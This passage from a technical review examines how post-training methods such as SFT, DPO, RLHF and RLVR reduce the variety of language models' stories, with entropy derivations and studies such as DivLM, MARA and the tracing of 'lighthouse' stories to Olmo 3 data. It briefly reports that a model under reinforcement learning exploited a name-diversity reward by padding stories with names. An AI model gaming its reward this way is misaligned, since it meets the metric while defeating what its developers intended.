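The choice of winners mattered most. With randomly chosen pairs, OLMo gave 5.76 different answers, hardly more than before training, and without the rewriting step it gave 6.64. Samuel and colleagues did not test the method without its safety filter, so the filter's contribution to the low rate of harmful answers is unknown.

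When the training prompts came from the Reddit writing forum that Chung and colleagues had used, Qwen's harmful answers rose from 4.2 to 7.5 percent, though the margins of error again overlapped. Chung and colleagues' weighted DPO, trained on the forum's human stories, gave more variety (6.83 different answers against 5.88) but raised harmful answers to 29.6 percent. It also badly damaged instruction following, so the model had probably lost much of its assistant training, not only its caution.

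ReDiPO shows that a model can keep refusing harmful requests while giving more varied answers to harmless ones. Few of those answers were long stories, and Samuel and colleagues did not measure variety in long fiction. Still, nothing in the result suggests that a model must give repetitive answers to harmless requests in order to refuse harmful ones.

The experiment doesn't rule out existing safety training as a cause of narrowing. All three assistants already had a narrow creative range when it began, and harmlessness data could have caused part of that narrowing even though later training reversed it. Safety examples might teach a cautious tone that carries over into harmless stories, or repeat the same words often enough for the model to pick them up.

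When Llama was trained with ordinary DPO, the number of different answers it gave fell from 5.16 to 3.67, while the share of harmful answers rose from 22.5 to 36.7 percent. Both changes exceed the margins of error. This suggests that preference optimization for answer quality can narrow a model's range while making it less safe, although it changed little in the other two models.

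## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and its effect on fiction

Many recent assistants write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them with SFT on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by another model, and with RLVR on mathematics and code. Some finished models can either reason before answering or answer directly with the same weights, so reasoning before an answer is separate from both kinds of training.

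Reasoning traces often come from only one or two teacher models, so a student may pick up their habits in fiction as well as in mathematics. Olmo 3's Think lineage, which had two such teachers, lost most of its variety at SFT. In RLVR the model learns from its own attempts, so it doesn't pick up another writer's habits, but the training can concentrate probability on a few of the approaches the model already had. Thinking before writing might widen a model's range of stories if it considers several plots, or narrow the range if it settles on the most obvious plot each time.

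### How RLVR lowers entropy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. They tracked the average entropy of the models' next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one token is certain. Without a KL penalty, entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling toward zero. On average, 73 percent of the loss in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

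Accuracy R and entropy H followed the same kind of curve throughout:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. The exponential of an entropy is an effective number of choices, as in the Vendi score, so under the formula accuracy rises linearly as the effective number of next tokens falls. At zero entropy, only one choice is left and accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a. Cui and colleagues fitted the constants to the first 36 steps and predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models 200 steps later to within about half a point in mathematics and two points in code.

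Entropy falls because the rewards mostly go to answers that the model already favors. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, the answers to one problem form a group. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. For a simplified model in which training can adjust each answer separately, Cui and colleagues derive the approximate change in entropy at each step:

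change in H ≈ −η Cov(log p, p A)

Here p is an answer's probability, A is its advantage and η is the learning rate. When more probable answers tend to have higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

Suppose a model solves a problem one way 80 percent of the time and another way 20 percent, or 1.65 effective choices. If only the common way gives the right answer, training might shift the shares to 90 and 10 percent, or 1.38 effective choices. If only the rare way works, the shares might become 70 and 30 percent, or 1.84 effective choices. Rewarding rare answers raises entropy, at least at first. But models tend to be right about mathematics when they are confident, and in a test with Qwen2.5-7B the covariance stayed positive throughout training.

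When Cui and colleagues limited the updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, the models kept more entropy and became more accurate. They add that the curve relating accuracy to entropy may not be universal, since studies with other models or other kinds of training data found different patterns.

### Coverage over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured what a model can do in many attempts using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, its pass@1 is 5 percent but its pass@128 is 99.9 percent. A model that always solves 80 of 100 problems and never solves the rest scores 80 percent at any k.

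Models trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

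When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it improved slightly but still did worse than the base model. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that strengthening the penalty in RLHF reduced variety.

SFT on reasoning traces had the opposite effect on coverage. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which Yue and colleagues attribute to reasoning patterns learned from the teacher. This doesn't show that the model's stories become more varied, because pass@k counts the problems a model can solve within k attempts, not the number of ways it solves them.

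### What carries over to stories

Both studies use tasks with checkable answers. When reinforcement learning trains a model on stories instead, the reward depends on a judge's taste. By the covariance formula, stories should become more alike if the judge favors those the model already tends to write, and more varied if the judge favors unusual ones. GRPO can also magnify a slight preference. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a group of stories in which half score 0.70 and half 0.71 produces the same advantages as one in which half score 0 and half 1.

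Training only on mathematics doesn't reward stories, so any effect on fiction must carry over from the mathematics. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measured how far the effects of training spread between mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR and sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems at successive checkpoints. The answers grew steadily more alike in wording, meaning and logical relation to one another.

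They then counted three-word fragments of symbolic reasoning that recurred in many answers to the same problem. Early in training, the counts were almost equal for problems in the training data (856) and problems outside it (840). By step 200, they had risen to 4,673 for problems in the training data and 3,476 for those outside it. Boilerplate phrases such as "To solve this problem" spread more slowly than the symbolic fragments.

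*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that what it calls prompt entropy fell faster for prompts from the training domain than for others. If the effect keeps weakening as prompts become less like the training problems, RLVR on mathematics should change fiction only a little. This is consistent with the OLMo lineages, where RLVR changed stories only slightly, although DPO had already narrowed those models.

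### Stories written with and without thinking

Few studies directly compare stories written with and without reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* does so for Qwen3 30B, which can answer in either mode. When a Qwen3 story was the reference, the model's other story on the same prompt was more similar to it than the rival candidate was 89.8 percent of the time with thinking and 83.5 percent without. Thinking apparently made the stories somewhat more alike, but a six-point gap in one model is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

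The paper also compares the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3.1, but the sentence reporting the result contradicts its own figures. Even a clear result would not isolate the effect of thinking, because the two versions were trained differently.

### Rewards for good writing

Training with a checkable reward can make writing worse even if it doesn't affect variety. *RLMR* (2025) trained a model only to satisfy checkable constraints in its instructions. Its score on one instruction-following benchmark rose from 74.78 to 83.94 percent, but its writing quality fell from 6.14 to 5.73. Training only on a reward model for writing raised quality to 6.35 but lowered the benchmark score to 68.42 percent, so *RLMR* combines the two rewards. These scores measure the quality of single texts, so a model could score well by writing the same good story every time.

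*RISE-RL* (2026) measures variety as well as quality. Its method uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet, and gives the model guidance on criteria it keeps failing. Starting from Qwen3-4B, the method improved every measured aspect of writing quality and raised a combined diversity score for sets of six responses by 5.8 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the rubric scores made coherence and style worse. The diversity gain is small and relative to a model that had already been post-trained, but it shows that reinforcement learning for quality can preserve variety.

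### A reward for varied stories

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, added variety to the reward. Their method, DivLM, has two phases, and they tested it mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They first continued the base model's pre-training on passages from 150 books. This alone would leave a model that follows instructions poorly, so they subtracted the base model's weights from the finished assistant's and added 60 percent of the difference to the book-trained model. This difference combines the effects of all the post-training stages. Adding more of it made the stories more reliable but less varied.

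The second phase used GRPO on 3,000 prompts from the Reddit writing forum, with ten stories per prompt. A judge model and a few simple rules checked whether each story followed its prompt, avoided comments outside the story and had a proper ending. The quality reward was the average of these three checks, except that malformed text received −1. Stories that passed at least two checks also earned a diversity reward, the average of their scores for genre, tone, style and names.

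The first three scores are highest when the ten stories are spread evenly over nine genres, three tones (humorous, somber and neutral) and three styles (descriptive, action-focused and dialogue-heavy). If nine stories are somber and one is humorous, each somber story scores 0.17 for tone and the humorous one 0.67. For names, the score is

(1 − average share of the other stories that contain each name)^5

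A story whose only name is Elias scores 0 if the other nine stories in its group also contain an Elias, and (8/9)^5 ≈ 0.55 if just one of them does. In an early version, the model exploited this score by adding more names to its stories. It used 62 different names per group of ten stories, compared with the original assistant's 28. A cap in the formula reduced the number to 26.

For comparison, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also trained Llama with Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which rewards both diversity and quality, with Chung and colleagues' weighted DPO, with GRPO without the books, and with a version of DivLM that used embedding distance as its diversity reward. The table gives their results for 100 test prompts. The diversity score is the average of the four parts of the reward, and the embedding distance is on a scale half the size of the earlier one.

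| Llama-3.1-8B | Basic quality | Diversity score | Style score | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished assistant | 0.922 | 0.378 | 0.291 | 0.125 |
| After the books, before GRPO | 0.742 | 0.570 | 0.546 | 0.174 |
| GRPO without the books | 0.994 | 0.447 | 0.349 | 0.167 |
| Books, then GRPO for embedding distance | 0.959 | 0.486 | 0.237 | 0.230 |
| DivLM | 0.990 | 0.705 | 0.644 | 0.226 |
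| DQO | 0.983 | 0.380 | 0.294 | 0.135 |
| Weighted DPO | 0.534 | 0.638 | 0.435 | 0.236 |

DivLM was trained on the diversity score, so its high score is partly circular. Embedding distance is better evidence because it was not part of the reward. Human stories on the same prompts had an average embedding distance of 0.297. DivLM reached 76 percent of that level, up from 42 percent for the original assistant. Gemma-2-9B rose from 42 to 60 percent using settings chosen for Llama.

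Three human judges also found DivLM's stories more varied than those of the two rival methods. They rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, and DivLM averaged 3.87 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 2.95 for weighted DPO and 2.82 for DQO. DivLM and DQO both scored about 4.0 for quality. Weighted DPO scored 1.8, far lower than expected from Chung and colleagues' own results, though Samuel and colleagues had also found that it damaged instruction following. The judges did not rate the original assistant.

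The gain in variety before GRPO may have come from training the model on the books. But the model also had only 60 percent of the assistant's post-training, and weakening post-training increases variety by itself.

The GRPO run without the books is the cleaner test of reinforcement learning because it started from the finished assistant. It used the same algorithm that developers use for RLVR, with a KL penalty, and embedding distance rose from 0.125 to 0.167. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to narrow fiction, and it widens the range when it rewards unusual stories, as one would expect from the covariance formula.

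The choice of reward also seems to affect which kinds of variety a model loses. The version trained for embedding distance started from the same book-trained model as DivLM. Its stories moved farther apart in their embeddings but became less varied in style and tone, which earned no reward. Its style score fell from 0.546 to 0.237, below the original assistant's, and its tone score fell from 0.532 to 0.360. The quality checks may have caused this loss, perhaps because one style made it easier to finish a story, or GRPO may tend to reduce variety that isn't rewarded. A model trained on the quality checks alone would help separate these explanations, but Solati Dehkordi and Lampos did not train one.

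## Mathematical arguments that the training objectives reduce entropy

Preference optimization could narrow a model's range even if raters had no bias toward familiar text and training taught no assistant character. It maximizes a reward, and a model can earn the highest average reward by writing only the highest-scoring answers. This argument does not apply to SFT, whose objective penalizes that kind of concentration.

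### Why SFT copies the spread of its data

Let q(y) be the share of the training examples for a prompt that give the answer y, and p(y) the probability that the model gives it. The average SFT loss is

−Σ q(y) ln p(y)

The average loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match those of its training examples, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce the spread of those examples. Suppose half the example stories are set in a lighthouse and half on a farm. A model that gives each setting a probability of 50 percent has an average loss of 0.69. If it raises the probability of a lighthouse to 90 percent, the average loss rises to 1.20, because it now gives the farm stories a probability of only 10 percent.

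SFT therefore produces a narrow model when the data are narrow, but not necessarily when they are broad. Real training falls short of this ideal. Most prompts come with only one example answer, so the model has to infer the range of good answers from similar prompts, and repeated passes over a small data set can teach it one answer too firmly. Klypa and Cherednichenko also found that SFT neglects infrequent patterns.

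The SFT examples may also be narrow because other chat models wrote them, as in Olmo 3's Think lineage. Reinforcement learning could have already made those teacher models less diverse, and SFT could have copied their narrower output. The large loss of diversity during SFT is therefore not evidence that the SFT objective itself reduces entropy.

### The optimum of preference optimization

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty. With p_ref for the reference model's probabilities and r(y) for the reward of an answer, the objective is

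Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / p_ref(y)]

The appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the best possible p. The trick is to define a new distribution,

p\*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / p\*(y)]

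The first term does not depend on the trained model. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. So the optimal model is p\*, which gives each answer its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

For example, the reference model might be equally likely to write two stories with rewards of 0.7 and 0.9. At β = 0.1, the higher-reward story becomes exp(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other and gets about 88 percent of the probability. At β = 0.05, it gets about 98 percent. The effective number of stories, calculated as the exponential of entropy as in the Vendi score, drops from 2 to 1.44 at β = 0.1 and 1.09 at β = 0.05.

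The effective number of stories can fall much further when the model starts with more of them. If a model has millions of equally likely stories whose rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the effective number falls by a factor of about 7 at β = 0.1 and about 3,000 at β = 0.05.

A reward gap of 0.2 reflects only a slight human preference. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in reward. A difference of 0.2 means that 55 percent of raters prefer the higher-reward answer. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy therefore favors the higher-reward story by 98 to 2, even though only 55 percent of raters prefer it.

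Without a KL penalty, all the probability would go to the single highest-scoring answer, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse. With the penalty, every answer the reference model could write keeps a nonzero probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. That is true only in the strictest sense of the term, because a story with a one-in-a-million chance of being written is still possible, but readers will almost never see it.

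### Rare stories with equal rewards

When two answers have the same reward, exp(r/β) cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. If the reference model writes a common story 8 percent of the time and a rare one 1 percent of the time, and both earn the same reward, the common story remains eight times as likely at any β. Preference optimization at its optimum thus doesn't restore variety that SFT removed, however good the removed stories were.

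A rare story can become more likely than a common one only if it scores higher, and β determines how much higher. To become equally likely in this example, the rare story needs an extra reward of β ln 8, which is about 0.21 at β = 0.1 and 0.10 at β = 0.05. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) can therefore make a rare story more likely if its reward is clearly higher, even while reducing variety overall.

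### GX-Chen and colleagues' diagnosis and remedy

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from this formula that the usual objective often has no varied solution. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer of two initially equally likely answers more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Better algorithms or more computing power would bring the model closer to this narrow optimum.

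Others blame the direction in which training measures KL divergence. The usual direction, reverse KL, penalizes a model heavily for producing outputs that are improbable under the target distribution but only lightly for leaving out probable ones. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to this "mode-seeking" tendency. *Beyond Mode Collapse* similarly argues that training reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds, and proposes approximating the opposite direction, forward KL.

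GX-Chen and colleagues reply that mode-seeking matters when a model is too simple to match its target. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks using either forward or reverse KL, so its diversity depends on the shape of the target. They also show that a forward KL penalty changes the target but does not reliably make it diverse.

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. In each batch of answers that the model writes, the algorithm finds those above the threshold and picks as the anchor z the one that the reference model finds most probable. Every good answer y then gets the reward

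r(z) + β ln [p_ref(z) / p_ref(y)]

The added term exactly cancels the advantage that the reference model gives common answers. If the common story in the example above is the anchor, the rare story receives the same reward plus 0.21 at β = 0.1.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to write 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under ordinary training, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers in every run but one. With MARA, it kept writing both about equally often in many runs.

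The optimum does not fully explain the ordinary runs. At the optimum, two equally rewarded answers should keep their reference ratio, yet most runs settled on 1, the likelier number at the start, and the rest settled on 2. Chance events during training must have pushed them past the optimum. The account in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, in which early successes reinforce themselves, fits these results better than one based only on the optimum.

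They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user conversations with a reward model and tested it on prompts from NoveltyBench. A second reward model, not used in training, scored quality. RLOO, like GRPO, is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Model | Quality | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
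| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA raised both quality and the variety of wording, but the variety of meaning stayed below its starting level. The forward KL version gave the largest number of different answers, but its lead over the untrained model could be chance, since the standard errors were about 0.25. Ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changed the number of different answers here, so MARA had little narrowing to repair.

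MARA may work less well for stories. It evens out the probability of individual texts, so a plot that the model can tell in a thousand wordings would still appear more often than one it can tell in ten. A long story would also receive a larger bonus than a short one, whether or not its plot was unusual, because each added token lowers the story's reference probability.

### How DPO departs from the optimum

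DPO's loss comes from the same formula. Solved for the reward, the formula gives the lead of a preferred answer w over a rejected answer l as

r(w) − r(l) = β ln [p(w) / p_ref(w)] − β ln [p(l) / p_ref(l)]

DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry model, where the unknown Z cancels, and maximizes the probability of the observed preferences. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible model, it would reach the same optimum as RLHF.

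Real preference data usually contain only one judgment per pair, so a story that 55 percent of raters would prefer is recorded as the winner, just like a story that everyone would prefer. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticizes DPO for treating such labels as certain. If the winner is certain to be preferred, the Bradley-Terry model implies that its reward is infinitely higher than the loser's. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, in a simplified model that can adjust each answer's probability separately, DPO then pushes the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's toward infinity, relative to the same ratio in the reference model. This happens whatever the value of β, so the penalty meant to keep the model near its starting point doesn't affect where training ends up.

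Olmo 3's Think lineage is close to this situation, because the larger model's answer is always preferred. Training stops long before any ratio becomes infinite, and a real model cannot adjust each answer separately. How far DPO overshoots therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as β.

The loss also doesn't determine where the probability goes. It depends on probability ratios, so training can reduce it by making rejected answers very rare without making preferred answers common. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) finds that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones. In the extreme case described in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, the trained model almost never writes anything like the preferred answers in its data. The freed probability could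 concentrate on a few texts or spread over many, which makes it less surprising that DPO's effect on variety differed between the experiments of Janiak and colleagues and those of Chung and colleagues, and between Olmo 3's Think and Instruct lineages.

### Separating entropy from the pull toward the reference model

The KL penalty does two jobs at once. Written out, the penalty term is

−β KL = β × (entropy of the trained model) + β × (average of ln p_ref over its answers)

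The entropy term rewards variety. The other term rewards answers with high probability under the reference model, and on its own it would favor that model's most likely answer. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) propose soft preference learning, which gives the two terms separate weights, α for the entropy term and β for the reference-model term.

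They first show that the usual single weight, β, amplifies the majority preference when raters disagree. If a share s of raters prefers one of two answers, that answer's probability at the optimum is proportional to p_ref × s^(1/β). Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, an 80 to 20 split among raters becomes probabilities of 99.9999 percent and 0.0001 percent.

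Slocum and colleagues extend this to trivial choices, such as which of two synonyms to use, and predict that the trained model will pick one nearly all the time. If neither synonym is preferred, the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio, so the prediction holds only when there is at least a slight preference and β is small. A 52 to 48 preference becomes a 69 to 31 split in the model's output at β = 0.1, but a 99.97 to 0.03 split at β = 0.01.

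With separate weights, the optimum is proportional to

p_ref^(β/α) × s^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. In the two-story example, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α to 0.2 lowers the better story's probability from 88 to 73 percent. The rare story benefits even when its reward is no higher, because its disadvantage shrinks from 8:1 to about 2.8:1. At α = 1, the model's answers match the raters' shares, apart from a remaining pull toward the reference model.

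Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward and describes the penalty as opposing it. The formulas support the second description, because removing the penalty would make the collapse complete. Slocum and colleagues are really objecting that the entropy part of the penalty has too little weight. To counter the collapse, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. Without a KL penalty, this makes probabilities proportional to rewards, so a model choosing between two stories with rewards of 0.7 and 0.9 would produce them 44 and 56 percent of the time.

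Raising α in soft preference learning is like raising the temperature, except that it acts on whole texts. A higher temperature flattens the distribution over each next token, so the model more often picks a nonsense token, which degrades the text after it. A higher α flattens the distribution over complete answers but keeps their ranking, so the best answer remains the most likely.

To test the method, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public set of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity. In all nine pairings, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised temperature. In six, it also beat DPO combined with other sampling methods that exclude improbable tokens. But quality declined as α rose. Slocum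 and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement among raters in this data set, about 37 percent, is random error, in which case some exaggeration of the majority view filters out mistakes.

They also asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. The model trained with ordinary DPO repeatedly wrote about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. With α set to twice β, the printed examples feature a Dr. Alanna with her mother and a Dr. Emma Hughes with her sister. The names and relatives vary more, but both stories are still about a distressed doctor and a gravely ill relative, and the second becomes hard to follow. As with MARA, it was easier to restore variety in surface details than in plot.

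In slides for the paper, Slocum and colleagues say that the diversity loss does not occur in SFT models, citing Kirk and colleagues among others. But Kirk and colleagues' main comparison could not show a loss at SFT, and Karouzos and colleagues later measured a large one.

### Predictions and gaps

The optimum applies to each prompt separately, so preference optimization should mainly make answers to the same prompt more alike. Kirk and colleagues' summaries and Li and colleagues' *New Yorker* endings broadly support this prediction.

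The prediction that a stronger KL penalty preserves variety has held up less well, since Kirk and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both found less variety with a stronger penalty. PPO also did not consistently narrow the models that Janiak and colleagues trained. The formula therefore predicts the size of the loss of variety poorly.

A larger gap is that the argument takes the rewards as given. It predicts that wherever rewards differ, the model will concentrate on the stories that score highest, whether those are conventional or strange. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos made a model more varied by using the same kind of objective with a reward for unusual stories.

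For the same reason, the formula cannot explain why models from different companies converge. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each trained on different rewards, their models should concentrate on different stories, yet Hamilton and Mimno found the same lighthouse and keeper in all of them. The models must share something that the formula does not specify, either in the reference probabilities or in the rewards. Similar pretraining text or SFT examples could produce similar reference probabilities, and raters with similar tastes could produce similar rewards. If those raters prefer familiar text, their preference also adds to the exponent on p_ref, which makes common stories more likely relative to rare ones even at equal quality.

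## Tracing repeated story elements to training data

Chat models from different companies tell such similar stories that their training probably overlaps somewhere, and shared text is the easiest overlap to search for. Hamilton and Mimno, who collected the 20,000 lighthouse stories, searched training data for the stories' most repeated words. Of the four models they studied, only the Allen Institute's OLMo 7B Think has public post-training data, so any conclusion about the other three is an inference from that one.

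### Eleven words

Hamilton and Mimno chose the words by having a language model list the first names, professions and settings in the stories, copying each item exactly. For each category, they plotted how many stories the list of words covered as it grew, and used changepoint detection to find where the curve bent. The words before the first bend became the core words: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions (keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor) and one place (lighthouse).

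At least one core word occurs in 88.3 percent of the stories. "Lighthouse" occurs in 51.2 percent and "Elias" in 26.5 percent. The table gives occurrences per million tokens for each model and for 272,600 human stories from the Reddit writing forum.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B Think | Human stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 1.3 |
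| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 2.8 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.03 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 | 6.5 |
| baker | 0 | 36 | 299 | 66 | 6.2 |
| mayor | 0 | 4 | 312 | 272 | 12.7 |
| clockmaker | 0 | 258 | 123 | 27 | 0.1 |
| fisherman | 52 | 11 | 77 | 89 | 2.8 |
| librarian | 18 | 15 | 23 | 304 | 4.5 |
| conductor | 113 | 12 | 159 | 1 | 2.5 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 3.0 |

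Hamilton and Mimno report that the eleven words as a group turn up at similar rates across the models, but the names differ. Gemini favors Elias, GPT favors Mara and OLMo favors Elara, while Claude hardly uses any of the three. All four models share the lighthouse and its keeper, so a common source of training text would explain the setting better than the names.

The words are rare in human fiction. At most 1.4 percent of the forum stories contain any of them, a limit found by adding up the number of stories that contain each word. Hamilton and Mimno also found the words uncommon in published literature and in pre-training data, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on raters' taste for familiar text. The words were picked because they are frequent in the models' stories, so some excess there was inevitable. But "lighthouse" is about a thousand times as frequent in those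 stories as in the forum stories, far more than selection could produce.

### The stage counts

Hamilton and Mimno then searched the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data for the core words, using a language model to tell fiction from other text. The last column below is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

| Stage | Stories with a core word | Share of the stage's stories | All stories |
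|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,092 | 3.0% | 70,000 |
| DPO | 548 | 8.0% | 6,900 |
| Reinforcement learning | 370 | 10.9% | 3,400 |

The counts add up to 3,010, although the text of the paper gives 3,053. The discrepancy is too small to matter here.

Core-word stories make up a larger share of the data at each stage, but their number falls. About 70 percent of them are in the SFT data. Ettinger and colleagues also trained on the SFT data twice and the preference data only once, which further increased the model's exposure to the SFT stories. SFT therefore looks responsible for the lighthouses when judged by exposure, although the later stages do when judged by the share of core-word stories.

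Even where repeated elements are most common in the training data, they appear far less often than in the models' stories. If SFT reproduced the mix of its examples, about 3 percent of OLMo's stories would contain a core word. Many of the other stories in the post-training data feature copyrighted characters or adult content.

Preference optimization could close that gap without a strong preference. The formula for its optimum shows that, at β = 0.1, a reward advantage of about 0.55 is enough to raise a kind of story from 3 to 88 percent of the output. That advantage corresponds to 63 percent of raters choosing that kind of story. The rising density fits this explanation, since a preference stage with more lighthouse stories has more chances to reward them.

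The prompts could also account for much of the gap. A model learns which answers go with which requests, and a story about a copyrighted character usually answers a request that names the character. If lighthouse stories make up a large share of the answers to requests that name no character, such as "Write a story", SFT alone could make them common in this test even if they were only 3 percent of the stories overall. Counting core words by type of prompt would help separate the two explanations.

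### Why the density could rise without amplification

In the Think lineage, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT answers to chat prompts, while Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers for DPO. If Qwen3 32B uses these words more often than DeepSeek-R1 does, that alone would raise their density from SFT to DPO. The prompts also differ between the two stages, and about 34,000 of the 200,000 preference prompts come from two collections that the SFT data did not use.

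A story's effect in preference training also depends on whether it is the chosen or the rejected answer. A lighthouse that appears only in the rejected answer becomes less likely, and if both answers have one, the effects largely cancel out.

Filtering can raise the density as well. The general chat prompts for reinforcement learning came partly from WildChat, which contains a lot of role-play. In an intermediate version of this data, the characters Natsuki and Monika appeared 1,284 and 1,243 times. Ettinger and colleagues limited every character to ten mentions. Removing such stories raises the share of all the others, including those with lighthouses. If filters removed three quarters of the stories without a core word from the SFT mix and none of those with one, the share of stories with a core word would reach 10.9 percent.

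Reinforcement learning also complicates tracing because the model learns from answers it writes itself. Core words in those answers may come from earlier stages, however the last stage then affects them. Part of the reward doesn't depend on content. For the 30,186 instruction-following prompts in the Think data, an answer receives a reward of 1 if it meets every stated constraint, such as a word limit, and 0 otherwise. If length is the only constraint, a lighthouse story receives the same reward as any other story that meets it.

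Core words are densest in the reinforcement learning stage, but in the OLMo lineages that stage changed story variety less than DPO or SFT did. This is a reason to distrust density as a guide to which stage narrows stories most.

The direct test is to remove the 3,010 stories, repeat the training and see whether the lighthouses disappear. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain any model, so their evidence for amplification is only correlational. An easier test, which requires no training, is to send the same five prompts to Olmo 3's released SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. This would show at which stage lighthouses become common, but not which documents are responsible.

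### The safety dataset

The highest rate that Hamilton and Mimno report comes from a safety dataset, where 23 of only 101 stories (22.8 percent) contain a core word. If these stories were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 16 and 32 percent, still well above the rate for any whole stage. But safety prompts are often written in batches to a common pattern, and stories that answer near-identical prompts are weaker evidence than independent ones.

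Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training favors the safest examples. A story about a lighthouse keeper has no copyrighted characters and no sex, unlike much of the other fiction in the training data. A model that learns to avoid such material might fall back on the remaining stories, which would explain how a small group of them came to dominate. They did not test this, and it does not explain why the model would settle on lighthouses when stories about farms or railway stations are just as safe.

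### From matching text to finding causes

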